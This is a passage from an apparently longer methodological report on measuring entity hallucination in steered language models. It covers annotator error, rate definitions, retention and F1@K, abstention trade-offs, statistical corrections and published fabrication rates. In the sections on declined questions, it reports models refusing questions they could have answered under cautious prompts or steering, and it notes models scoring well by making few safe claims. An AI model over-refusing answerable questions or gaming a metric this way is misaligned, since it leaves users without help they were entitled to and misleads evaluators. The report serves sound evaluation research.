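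change in observed rate = (s − f) × change in true rate

With these figures, s − f is 0.648, so a fall of five percentage points in the true rate is measured as 3.2 points. The relative change shrinks much more, because false flags add a large and nearly constant amount to the measured rates before and after the fall.

Missed errors distort the comparison less than wrong flags do. If people checked every flagged entity and removed the wrong flags, the observed rates would be 8.1% and 4.0%. Both would be too low, but the second would still correctly be about half the first. At a true rate of 10%, people would have to check about 22 of every 100 entities by hand.

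A cheaper option is to solve the equation for the true rate:

t = (observed rate − f) / (s − f)

The estimated true rate is very sensitive to f. An observed rate of 22.3% implies a true rate of 15% if f is 12%, 10% if f is 15.8%, and about 4% if f is 20%. A study that corrects its rates this way therefore needs a precise estimate of f from its own texts, not one borrowed from another study.

### When the calculation applies

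The calculation assumes that inserted errors resemble natural ones, which is doubtful. The inserted errors were changes to true statements from Wikipedia, so a searcher could usually find a page with the correct date or number. There is often no such page for something a model invented. The annotator may still catch these inventions, because it can answer "Insufficient Information", but the audit did not test this. True statements from Wikipedia are also easy to confirm, so f may be higher for other text. Obeso and colleagues say that the test may overstate how well the annotator works on real output.

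The formula also includes every entity in the denominator, but an entity that the annotator never extracts isn't counted. If the annotator misses supported entities as often as hallucinated ones, the observed rates for true rates of 10% and 5% become 24.2% and 20.0%. The relative fall is then about 17%, so the conclusion hardly changes.

More important for steering, the calculation assumes that the annotator makes the same mistakes on the original and steered text. Min and colleagues provide evidence that a checker's mistakes can depend on where the text came from. They compared human scores with those of two automatic checkers. One was ChatGPT with retrieved passages. The other accepted a fact only if a small Llama model accepted it based on the passages and the fact's wording also fitted text from the source well enough.

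| System that wrote the biographies | Human score | ChatGPT as checker | Llama-based checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5% | 47.6% | 41.1% |
| ChatGPT | 58.3% | 65.1% | 58.7% |
| PerplexityAI | 71.5% | 72.3% | 61.6% |

The Llama-based checker scored ChatGPT's biographies almost exactly right but scored PerplexityAI's ten points too low. As a result, it found PerplexityAI only 2.9 points more accurate than ChatGPT, while the gap in the human scores is 13.2 points. The ChatGPT-based checker was better at judging individual facts, but most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported facts, so its scores were too high. Both checkers ranked the three systems correctly. However, a test of steering usually has to detect a smaller difference than the ones in this table, and ranking very different systems correctly does not show that a checker can do so.

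Steering could easily change f. Suppose it leaves the true rate at 10% but makes the model use well-known names more often. These are easier to confirm, so f falls from 15.8% to 10%, and the observed rate drops from 22.3% to 17.1%. That is a larger drop than if steering had halved the errors and left f unchanged. Conversely, if steering halved the errors but also led the model to give more obscure details, raising f to 20%, the observed rate would rise slightly, to 23.0%. To rule out changes in f, a study would have to audit the annotator separately on the original and the steered text.

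### Entities that are hard to check

Obscure people are the most likely source of such a difference. In Min and colleagues' human evaluation, ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the least known. Models do make more errors about obscure people, but part of the fall may come from Wikipedia's thinner coverage of them. A true fact may also be on a different page from the one checked. PerplexityAI wrote that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul*, and an annotator marked this unsupported because Arbore's own page didn't mention it, although the newspaper's page did. Web search should reduce such mistakes, but only for facts that are online.

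Namesakes can make a false statement look true. If another Ingrid Solvang was born in Bergen, a search for the name and the city will find her, and the annotator may mark Text A's wrong birthplace as supported. A similar error can happen within a single page. PerplexityAI named King James II as the grandfather of the politician William Waldegrave. The Wikipedia page says James II was the grandfather of an earlier Waldegrave, the first holder of the family's title. A checker that matched only the surname and the king would accept the claim. Huang describes the same danger in searches that build on earlier results, where one mistaken identity can lead to a coherent answer about the wrong subject.

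For facts that change, such as the latest host of the Summer Olympics, the label depends on the date of the search. If researchers check the steered and unsteered texts on different dates, the same name could get different labels. They can avoid this by checking both texts at the same time and saving the pages that the search returns.

Several sources may also repeat the same mistake. Huang points out that several retrieved pages can derive from a single article, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. On Wikipedia, for example, a table lists one debut director award for film producer Sajid Nadiadwala's *Kick*, but a sentence elsewhere refers to various awards and cites a news article that does not support it. PerplexityAI repeated that sentence, and an annotator that stopped at the first matching result would have confirmed it.

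Finally, two annotators can agree about every fact and still report different rates because they divide the text differently. The spans extracted by Obeso and colleagues' annotator range from short ones, such as "1948" and "Justice Scalia", to longer ones, such as "Bachelor's degree in sociology in 1959" and "PRWeek's Agency of the Year (2013, 2015, and 2017)". If one of those three years were wrong, the annotator could mark only that year or the whole award. In Text A, if an annotator treats "Bergen on 12 May 1921" as a single hallucinated span, the supported date is no longer counted separately, and the rate rises from 5 in 20 (25%) to 5 in 19 (26%). If the annotator instead treats the invented book and its invented medal as one span, the rate falls to 4 in 19 (21%). Steering can therefore change the measured rate without changing any of the facts, if it changes how a model combines details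 in a sentence.

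## Computing a rate and comparing two models

Suppose researchers steer the model that wrote Text A at two different strengths and ask it for Solvang's biography again at each. The first result, Text B, is short, with 7 supported entities and 1 hallucinated entity, the birthplace Bergen. The second, Text C, is nearly as long as Text A. It omits the invented book and medal and replaces the wrong academy with "a learned society". It has 15 supported entities and 2 hallucinated ones, the wrong birthplace and the wrong doctorate year, both kept from Text A. Assume that every supported entity in B and C also appeared in A.

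The entity hallucination rate falls from 25% in Text A to 12.5% in Text B and 11.8% in Text C. The two strengths look almost equally good on this measure, even though Text B lacks more than half of the original's true details.

### Rates per entity, per response and per 1,000 words

A study can also report the share of responses with at least one hallucinated entity, or the number of hallucinated entities per 1,000 words. If Texts A, B and C have 250, 100 and 200 words, their rates are 20, 10 and 10 hallucinated entities per 1,000 words. Each text has at least one hallucinated entity, so the share of responses with one is 100% in all three cases.

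A model can lower any of these rates without becoming more accurate. Adding well-known true entities lowers the rate per entity, and adding general remarks about mosses lowers the rate per 1,000 words. The share of responses with an error depends heavily on length. If each entity had an independent 5% chance of being false, 40% of responses with 10 entities would contain an error, as would 87% of those with 40. Researchers who study image descriptions often report two rates for this reason. Huang explains that the CHAIR metric used in that field has one score for the share of mentioned objects that are hallucinated and another for the share of captions with at least one such object.

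With many responses, researchers also have to choose how to average. If response i has Hᵢ hallucinated entities out of Eᵢ, then over n responses

pooled rate = (H₁ + … + Hₙ) / (E₁ + … + Eₙ)

average rate = (H₁/E₁ + … + Hₙ/Eₙ) / n

Long responses count for more in the pooled rate, while every response counts equally in the average rate. For example, a model writes two biographies with 40 entities each. In the one about a famous person, 2 entities are false (5%), and in the one about an obscure person, 20 are false (50%). The pooled rate and the average rate are both 27.5%. Steering then shortens the obscure person's biography to 10 entities, 5 of them false, and leaves the other unchanged. The pooled rate drops to 7 in 50, or 14%, but the average rate is still 27.5%, because the share of false entities in each biography is the same as before.

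A response with no entities, such as a refusal, has no rate. *MisleadQA* (2026), a test of how models handle misleading context, treats a rate with an empty denominator as undefined, not zero. Entering zero would give a refusal the same rate as a biography with no fabricated entities. Leaving the response out, however, makes the steered and unsteered averages cover different prompts. A study can avoid both problems by comparing rates only on prompts that both versions answered and reporting refusals separately.

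### Supported entities, retention and F1@K

The simplest check on a falling error rate is to count the supported entities. Text A has 15, Text B has 7 and Text C has 15. Retention is the share of Text A's supported entities that also appear in the other text, which is 7/15 (47%) for Text B and 15/15 (100%) for Text C.

Retention needs a baseline because a model that samples its words rarely writes the same biography twice. If a second unsteered draft kept only 12 of Text A's 15 supported entities, Text B's 47% retention should be compared with 80%, not 100%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes this kind of test, comparing two samples from the same model to measure how much they differ by chance alone.

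Retention also gives no credit for new true entities. If a steered biography replaced ten of Text A's supported entities with ten other true ones, retention would be 33%, although the reader might be equally well informed. F1@K, the LongFact score, does not have this problem because it only counts supported facts, up to a target number K. Adapted to entities, with S supported and H hallucinated entities in a response, it combines

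precision: P = S / (S + H)

recall: R = min(S/K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S = 0

F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. For Text B with K = 15, precision is 7/8 = 0.875 and recall is 7/15 = 0.467, so F1@K is 0.61.

| Measure | Text A | Text B | Text C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported entities | 15 | 7 | 15 |
| Hallucinated entities | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Entity hallucination rate | 25% | 12.5% | 11.8% |
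| Hallucinated entities per 1,000 words | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Retention | – | 47% | 100% |
| F1@K, K = 7 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| F1@K, K = 15 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| F1@K, K = 30 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.64 |

Text B scores lower than the unsteered original with K = 15, but higher than the original and almost as high as Text C with K = 7, so whether steering seems to help can depend on the choice of K. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes K as the number of supported facts that a user wants, but researchers seldom know that number unless the task supplies the facts. For example, one task in *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) requires the model to include every claim in its input, so K is the number of those claims.

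Song and colleagues set K to the median number of facts extracted from all the responses under comparison. In a study of steering, short answers would then lower the K used to score them. If the comparison consisted of Text A and two versions like Text B, the median would be 8 entities, and Text B would score 0.875, above Text A's 0.857. Setting K from the unsteered responses, before anyone sees the steered ones, prevents this.

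### Recall without a complete answer

F1@K measures recall against a number of facts, so seven minor details count as much as seven important ones. Other methods use a list of facts that the response should contain. *LongRecall* (Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei, 2025) defines recall as the share of these reference facts that the generated text states or implies. Some datasets provide the list, such as QAMPARI, whose questions have an average of 13 correct answers each.

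Even with a list, matching the facts is difficult. In one illustration, the reference answer names film directors who influenced European cinema. The generated answer refers to Federico Fellini only as "Il Maestro", so a search for his name would miss him. It also mentions "Bergman Jr.", who is not the Ingmar Bergman of the reference, and mentions Jean-Luc Godard only as an inspiration for another director. A search for those surnames would wrongly count both as matches.

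Ardestani and colleagues look first for generated facts with similar wording and then, if none fits, for facts with a similar meaning. A language model checks whether the candidates imply the reference fact. On 900 QAMPARI cases, this three-stage method matched facts with an F1 score of 0.86. Searching for exact names scored 0.78, and giving the same language model everything in one prompt scored 0.52. On ExpertQA, where experts' answers are ordinary paragraphs, the three-stage method scored only 0.53. The labels treated as correct came from another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, which had agreed well with human annotators on 80 pairs from each dataset.

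The same method could measure retention, with Text A's supported entities as the reference list. The ExpertQA result suggests the method would make many mistakes if each entry were a whole sentence. Short entries such as "studied at the University of Oslo" are closer to those in QAMPARI and should be easier to match.

For most open-ended questions, nobody has written a list. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, build one by retrieving documents about the question and having a language model extract facts from them. They object to K because the right number of facts depends on the question and the detail requested, which the behaviour of other models cannot reveal. A language model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. If r and s are these two ratings, the fact's weight is

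weight = α(r − 1)/4 + β(s − 1)/4

where α and β set the balance between them. The weighted recall is the total weight of the covered facts divided by the total weight of all the reference facts.

Suppose the reference list for Solvang had three facts and α and β were both 1. Her date of birth is rated 5 and 5, so its weight is 2. Her studies at Oslo are rated 5 and 4, for a weight of 1.75. Her summers on Svalbard are rated 3 and 2, for a weight of 0.75. A biography that leaves out only the Svalbard summers has a plain recall of 67% and a weighted recall of 83%. If it leaves out only her date of birth instead, plain recall is still 67% but weighted recall is 56%.

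Jafari and colleagues tested six models and found that they covered a few important facts better than the full list. Their biography results also show how much precision depends on the documents retrieved. GPT-4o mini's precision was only 13.3%, compared with the 58.3% that human annotators gave the older ChatGPT for the same people. The newer model is unlikely to be that much less accurate. The retrieved text yielded an average of 11.4 reference facts per person and probably omitted much of what a biography could truthfully include. Comparing two versions of a model against the same list is safer than interpreting either score alone, unless steering changes how often the model mentions facts outside the list.

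### Dropping a detail or making it less precise

Omitting a doubtful entity is a gain if the harm from a possible error outweighs the value of a possible truth. Let a true entity be worth 1 to the reader and a false one cost c. An entity that has probability p of being true is worth including if p > c(1 − p), which is the same as

p > c / (1 + c)

If a false entity does as much harm as a true one does good, the model should include any entity that is more likely true than false. If a false entity does three times as much harm, the model should include only entities that are more than 75% likely to be true.

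The same reasoning applies to whole texts. Text B has 4 fewer false entities than Text A and 8 fewer true ones, so it is better only if c is greater than 2. Text C is better than Text A for any positive c, since it loses no true entities. Text B is better than Text C only if c is greater than 8. A lawyer who might cite a nonexistent court case in a filing could reasonably set c that high, but someone reading about a botanist out of curiosity probably would not.

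Making a detail less precise is often better than deleting it. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) cites a 2023 Google demonstration in which the chatbot Bard claimed that the James Webb telescope took the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. Without "very first", the statement would have been true and still informative.

Goren and colleagues have the model split its answer into claims and state its confidence in each one. For each doubtful claim, the model writes a series of less specific versions, and a program selects the most specific version that passes a confidence threshold. The model then assembles the selected claims into a new text. They plotted the share of unsupported claims against the amount of information retained. The area under this curve, where smaller is better, was up to 35.61% smaller than when they deleted doubtful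 claims.

We can measure the information in a claim by how far it narrows down the possibilities, for example in bits, where each halving of the possibilities gives one bit. If births were spread evenly over a century, an exact date of birth would carry about 15.2 bits and the year alone about 6.6. Changing "12 May 1921" to "1921" would therefore keep about 44% of the information.

A count of entities does not measure lost precision well. The annotator must decide whether "1921" preserves the original entity or replaces it, and the entity gets either full credit for retention or none. "A learned society" in Text C is probably not an entity at all, so this true but vague statement counts as a deletion. Researchers can instead record how many of the original entities the steered text keeps, makes less precise or drops, and report the three numbers separately.

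### Questions a model may decline

Steering can also make a model refuse whole questions. If a model answers C of N questions correctly and W wrongly, and declines the rest, then

coverage = (C + W) / N

error among answers given = W / (C + W)

error per question asked = W / N

The third quantity is the product of the other two, so it can fall because the answers are better or because there are fewer of them.

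*KGHaluBench* (2026) asks models to describe entities from a knowledge graph and sorts each response as correct, hallucinated or abstained. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B were both correct on 38.80% of the questions, but Llama hallucinated on 30.00% and Gemma on 58.67%. Llama therefore answered 68.8% of the questions (its coverage) and Gemma 97.5%, and 44% of Llama's answers and 60% of Gemma's were hallucinated. A steering method that moved a single model from Gemma's rates to Llama's would be valuable, because it would reduce hallucinations without reducing the number of correct answers.

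The term "hallucination rate" can refer to any of these quantities. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) uses it for errors per question asked. *MedMemoryBench* (2026) divides by incorrect responses only and counts an unnecessary refusal as incorrect. Dividing Llama's hallucinations by its responses that were not correct gives 49%, so the same responses can yield a rate of 30%, 44% or 49%.

A score that combines correct answers, errors and refusals depends on the penalties it assigns. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) uses an index that subtracts points for wrong answers and scores refusals as zero. A model that refused every question would have ranked fourth against the 36 models tested, because nearly all of them gave more wrong answers than right ones.

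To see whether refusals are justified, researchers need to know which questions the model could have answered. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) first identifies the questions a model answers correctly under a baseline prompt, then measures how many of those it declines under a more cautious one. This is similar to retention, but for short answers. The check matters because caution often makes models decline questions they could have answered, as well as those they couldn't. In *PhantomBench* (2026), models that declined more questions about non-existent things also tended to decline more questions about real ones.

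A biography is rarely entirely right or entirely wrong, so for long text the entity rate replaces the error rate among answers. Suppose a model writes 100 biographies with 5 false entities in each, and after steering it declines 50 of the requests and writes the other 50 biographies exactly as before. The entity rate among the biographies it still writes is unchanged. False entities per request fall from 5 to 2.5, but the supported entities in the 50 biographies it no longer writes are also lost.

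### A fair comparison

A steering experiment requires choices such as the layer, the strength and the tokens to change. If researchers try several settings and report the best result on the same prompts, part of the apparent gain will be luck. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) uses a protocol that avoids this to test seven behaviours, including hallucination, in four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

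1. Raj computed each steering vector from one set of examples, as a difference of average activations.
2. On a second set, Raj selected the layer and measured the effect of strengths from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5.
3. Raj chose the strength with the largest effect among those that did not reduce scores on three general tests by more than a fixed limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, after allowing for sampling error.
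4. With the layer and strength fixed, Raj tested the model on new examples and new questions from the same three tests.

Effect sizes on the new examples closely matched those on the selection data, with a rank correlation of 0.945. Preserving the model's abilities was harder. Only 37.5% of the chosen settings passed both tests on new data under the 1-point limit, compared with 72.7% under the 3-point limit and 76.8% under the 5-point limit.

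Some of the failures at 1 point may be due to chance. The requirement applies to the lower end of a confidence interval, and two of the tests had 1,500 questions each in the final check. If steering changed 8% of the answers on such a test, correcting as many as it spoiled, the lower end would be more than a point below zero, and the setting would usually fail despite doing no overall harm.

Raj measured each behaviour by the probability the model gave to one of two supplied answers, and found that the effects carried over unevenly to free text. Settings that passed the three general tests could also damage other abilities. A study of biographies should therefore choose its steering strength on biographies kept separate from the final evaluation, and test some abilities that were not used to choose it.

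Several controls can show whether the vector's direction matters. The simplest is a random vector of equal length, which Huang recommends. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) used five such vectors and measured how far the real vector's effect exceeded theirs. The average excess varied little with the choice of random vector; in one condition, it ranged from 4.84 to 5.06 standardised units.

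A random vector may disturb a model less than a real vector of the same length, because later layers may respond weakly to a random direction. Raj therefore also matched control vectors to the real ones by KL divergence on text unrelated to the behaviour. KL divergence measures how much the model's output probabilities change. A third control used the original examples with their labels shuffled. The real vectors had much larger effects than all three controls.

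Steering should also be compared with a prompt that asks the model to be cautious, because prompting requires no access to the model's hidden states. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), an instruction alone reduced unwarranted answers to zero in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, though it also made them decline 10% of the items they could have answered. A steering method with the same result would offer little advantage over adding a sentence to the prompt. For biographies, the instruction might tell the model to leave out any name or date it is unsure of.

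To account for length, researchers should also compare Text B with an unsteered biography of about 100 words, which they can get by asking the model for that length. Cutting Text A off after eight entities would be less fair, since errors tend to become more common later in a biography. Researchers can learn even more by testing each method at several strengths and plotting hallucinated entities against supported ones. They can then compare steering with the cautious prompt where both give the same number of supported entities, or the same coverage if the model may refuse.

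Annotators should label the steered and unsteered texts in random order, without knowing which is which, because their expectations can influence how they label doubtful cases. Blinding is imperfect if steering leaves obvious signs, such as repeated phrases. It also cannot correct for an automatic annotator that makes different mistakes on the two kinds of text.

Fluency tests are needed because damaged text can have a low error rate. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) steered two models towards faults such as hallucination and toxicity to produce training examples for classifiers that detect them. They generated up to 256 tokens per response, because some failures appear only in longer text, and tracked coherence, diversity and length. Stronger steering consistently made the responses less varied. Only 41 of their 136 steering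 configurations produced better training data than prompting did. Although they were inducing errors, a vector that reduces hallucination could also make every biography sound alike.

### Why entities in one response are not independent

With 8,000 labelled entities, a hallucination rate may look very precise. If the rate is 15% and the entities are independent, its standard error, which measures how much the rate would typically vary between samples, is

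√(0.15 × 0.85 / 8,000) = 0.0040, or 0.40 percentage points

Entities in the same response share a subject, and a model with little information about Ingrid Solvang is likely to get several details wrong. An early mistake can also cause later ones. If the model confuses Solvang with another botanist, it may get her birthplace, university and employer wrong.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike the labels within a response are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than labels from different responses, and 1 if each response is entirely right or entirely wrong. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the standard correction to evaluations of language models. With m entities per response, the design effect is

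DE = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

and dividing the number of entities by DE gives the effective sample size. For 200 responses of 40 entities and ρ = 0.1, DE is 1 + 39 × 0.1 = 4.9. The 8,000 entities therefore carry about as much information as 1,630 independent ones. The standard error rises by a factor of √4.9, from 0.40 to 0.88 points, and the 95% confidence interval widens from 14.2–15.8% to 13.3–16.7%.

Longer responses would barely increase the effective sample size. It would be about 1,800 if each of the 200 responses had 80 entities, and it could not exceed 2,000 however long they were. Doubling the number of prompts to 400 instead would raise it to about 3,270.

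Unequal lengths make the estimate less precise. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* accounts for this by replacing m with m̄(1 + CV²), where m̄ is the average number of entities per answer and CV is the standard deviation divided by that average. If the average is 40 and the standard deviation is 20, DE rises from 4.9 to 5.9. This formula may overestimate DE somewhat, but steering that shortens only some answers does make lengths vary more.

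The value of 0.1 is an assumption. According to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, most intraclass correlations in practice lie between 0 and 0.20. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery in Gemini models, measured 0.171 among responses to the same prompt, so its 8,830 responses were equivalent to about 1,716 independent ones. Studies of steering should calculate the correlation from their own labels, since entities in one biography may be more closely related than separate answers to one prompt.

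Researchers often omit this correction. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on the reading test DROP but raised it by only 10% on another, RACE-H. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 study by Messing, which found that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small. Reporting 0.40 instead of 0.88 would be an understatement of about 55%.

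### Pairing and resampling by prompt

Using the same prompts for both models makes a comparison more precise, because a subject that is hard for one version is usually hard for the other. If each model's rate has a standard error SE and their results across prompts have a correlation r, the standard error of the difference is

SE_difference = SE × √(2 − 2r)

If each model's hallucination rate has a standard error of 0.88 points, the standard error of the difference is 1.24 points with separate prompts (r = 0) and 0.88 points with the same prompts and r = 0.5. For a fall of 2 points in the rate, the 95% interval would run from a fall of 4.4 points to a rise of 0.4 with separate prompts, and from a fall of 3.7 points to a fall of 0.3 with the same prompts. Only the comparison on the same prompts would clearly show an improvement.

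These formulas work for simple averages. A pooled rate is a ratio of two totals that both vary, and F1@K and retention are more complicated still. For such measures, researchers can use a bootstrap, which estimates the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes the version that resamples prompts. Applied to steering, it has three steps:

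1. Draw 200 prompts at random from the original 200, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. For each prompt drawn, take the complete responses of both models, and calculate each model's rate and the difference between them.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the differences form a 95% confidence interval.

If a draw contains the Solvang prompt twice, Texts A and C both count twice. They then contribute 10 false entities out of 40 for the unsteered model and 4 out of 34 for the steered one. Drawing individual entities instead would break up the biographies and make the interval too narrow.

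Related prompts also need to stay together when resampling. For a set like LongFact++, which has 20 questions on each topic, this means resampling whole topics. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, keeping related comparisons together widened the intervals by 11% to 27%.

Miller recommends sampling several answers to each question to reduce random variation. Answers to the same prompt must stay together in the bootstrap too. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how random the word choice is, just to reduce noise. Lowering it could change the hallucination rate itself, and the results would then describe a model that behaves differently from the one people use.

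A study that tests many vectors or strengths will find some apparent improvements by chance. Software such as *evalci* (2026) can adjust for the number of comparisons and resample related items together. But bootstrapping does not remove labelling bias, because the same wrong labels recur in every sample.

Failing to find a loss is also weaker evidence than showing that any loss is small. If retention is 3 points below its baseline, with an interval from a 12-point loss to a 6-point gain, the result is compatible with both no loss and a loss of about one true entity in eight. To claim that steering preserves true entities, researchers should decide in advance how large a loss they would accept, such as 5 points, and check that the interval excludes any larger loss.

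## How often current models fabricate names and facts

Published hallucination rates for models from 2025 and 2026 range from below 1% to above 98%. The tests use different writing tasks and calculate the rate from different totals, so the same model can appear near both ends of that range.

### Long answers

Developers report some of the lowest rates. According to Aigazine's summary of the GPT-5.2 system card (the report OpenAI published with the model), the version that reasons before it answers got 0.8% of claims wrong, and 5.8% of its responses had at least one major error. The prompts imitated real ChatGPT conversations, and an AI grader with web access labelled the answers. According to CCStartup (2026), the 5.8% is for answers written with web browsing, and the rate without it was 10.9%. The 0.8% and 5.8% rates would be consistent if a typical response had seven or eight independent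 claims.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of Astra on conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error. OpenAI measured how often Astra made any error and how often it repeated the one the user had reported. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both measures. OpenAI warns that error rates on such conversations are much higher than in ordinary use. The selection may also favour the newer model, because if Sol wrote some of the reported answers, the set contains known failures of Sol but none of Astra's.

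Independent researchers have measured much higher rates on harder questions. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, tested models on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. For the first three subjects, the procedure has four steps:

1. The model answers a question, such as how survival analysis handles incomplete observations, under an instruction to cite a source for its factual claims.
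2. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three answers.
3. A program extracts claims that come with a citation and samples five from each answer. With 100 conversations per subject, this gives up to 1,500 claims.
4. A judge built on GPT-5-mini searches the web, opens the cited source (including PDFs) and decides whether the reference is correct and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either test counts as hallucinated.

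For programming, the judge reads the whole response and marks it as hallucinated if its code installs, imports or calls something that does not exist. The first three columns of the table therefore show the share of claims that were hallucinated, while the last shows the share of responses.

| Model | Legal cases | Research papers | Medical guidelines | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 77.3% | 96.9% | 95.3% | 71.0% |
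| GPT-5, with reasoning | 46.9% | 87.3% | 83.8% | 41.2% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning and search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 84.1% | 85.9% | 31.7% |

All of these models now have successors. Web search cut the rates for research papers and medical guidelines by about a third for GPT-5.2 and about two-thirds for Opus 4.5, but it slightly raised GPT-5.2's rate on legal cases and Opus 4.5's on programming. More reasoning had no consistent effect either. On legal cases, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 46.4% without reasoning to 25.7% at the highest setting, while Opus 4.5's stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting, and Opus 4.5 cited more sources as reasoning increased.

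Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in later answers, and Fan and colleagues think this is why error rates for cited claims rise during a conversation. They sample the same number of claims from every answer so that models can't improve their scores by writing less. But a model that made only a few safe claims would still score well, because the benchmark doesn't measure recall.

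### One family of models, two very different rates

Fan and colleagues note that hallucination rates on LongFact are as low as about 1% for the GPT-5 family, even without browsing. On HalluHard, GPT-5 with reasoning but no browsing had a hallucination rate of 87.3% for claims about research papers.

The HalluHard questions are more specialised and the conversations are longer, but the main reason for the difference is probably how claims are checked. A claim passes on LongFact if a search finds support for it anywhere, whereas HalluHard requires support in the source that the model cited. Suppose Text A gave Solvang's correct date of birth but cited a real article that doesn't mention it. LongFact's checker would accept the date, but HalluHard's judge would label the claim a hallucination. A rate of 87.3% therefore does not mean that 87.3% of the claims were false.

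Many of them were false, though. For example, one model wrote that the question set SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the right paper, but that paper says the answers should not change over time.

The judge makes too few mistakes to explain the gap. Two postgraduate students checked more than 120 claims about research papers, and the judge agreed with them on 97.0% of the references and 87.9% of the support decisions. The students agreed with each other on 93.5% and 92.5%, respectively. SAFE, which uses only the short extracts shown in search results, agreed with them on 81.8% of the support decisions.

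### Things that do not exist

When a user asks about something invented, a model should say that it doesn't seem to exist. Bang and colleagues built a two-part test of this for HalluLens. In one part, they made up names of animals, plants and medicines, such as "Penapis lusitanica", and checked them against a fixed reference list. In the other, language models invented businesses, events and products. The score is the false acceptance rate, the share of prompts where the model describes the invented thing as if it were real.

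A model that refused every question would get a perfect score on this test, so the test needs a comparison with real things. Fan and colleagues made this comparison in a separate experiment with 350 short questions. For artworks and research papers, they used the same question templates for invented items and real but obscure ones, such as papers with fewer than 50 citations. The models usually declined to answer questions about the invented items but often gave wrong answers about the real, obscure ones.

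Fan and colleagues suggest that models guess about obscure titles because the training data contains some trace of them, which it doesn't for invented titles. If they are right, a low false acceptance rate is weak evidence of how a model handles obscure people and papers. The models also declined far more often here than in long answers. A model might say that it has never heard of the Halvard Medal when asked directly, but still write in a biography that Solvang won it.

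Anthropic publishes a related figure, which is how often a model points out the mistake in a question with a false premise. The premise doesn't have to involve an invented entity. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, by hugobowne, reports 80.0% for Claude Mythos Preview, 76.0% for Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. CCStartup reports 77.2% for Opus 4.7. Even the best of these models failed to point out about one false premise in five.

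### Knowing more and declining less

The newest results are for short questions that models answer from memory. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, with 68% of questions correct. Its net score, the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, is 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54.

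Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which divides wrong answers by all responses that were not correct. For Fable 5.1 this is 22 in 32, or about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 11%, which, together with its net score, implies that it answered about 59% of questions correctly and 5% incorrectly. Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly but gave wrong answers to most of the others, while Carbon declined to answer most of the questions it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%.

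Anthropic's own tests on the benchmark's public questions also show that a more knowledgeable model can make more errors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports 11% higher accuracy than for Opus 4.8, but also a 6% higher hallucination rate. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1, reports that the model declined fewer questions than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Mythos 5.1's net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error.

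### Requests for references

Invented references are easier to identify than most invented entities, because databases list nearly all published papers. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) measured how often models without web search named a paper that no index contains. The share of responses with such a reference ranged from 10.2% to 98.4% across models. For the five models released in 2026, 35.3% of responses had such a reference, and 31.8% were correct in every detail checked. The remaining third were presumably refusals or real papers with some details wrong.

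Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, but it answered only about half the time. Counting only the references it gave roughly doubles its rate, to about 20%. Only two of the 26 models ever declined to answer, so this correction doesn't change the rates of the other 24.

*GhostCite* covered 13 models, 40 research fields and 375,000 citations. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that fabrication rates in *GhostCite* ranged from 14% to 95%. The same paper cites a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder, in which GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its citations and GPT-4 fabricated 18%. The rates for newer models are not clearly lower, but the studies used different subjects and prompts, so they can't show a trend.

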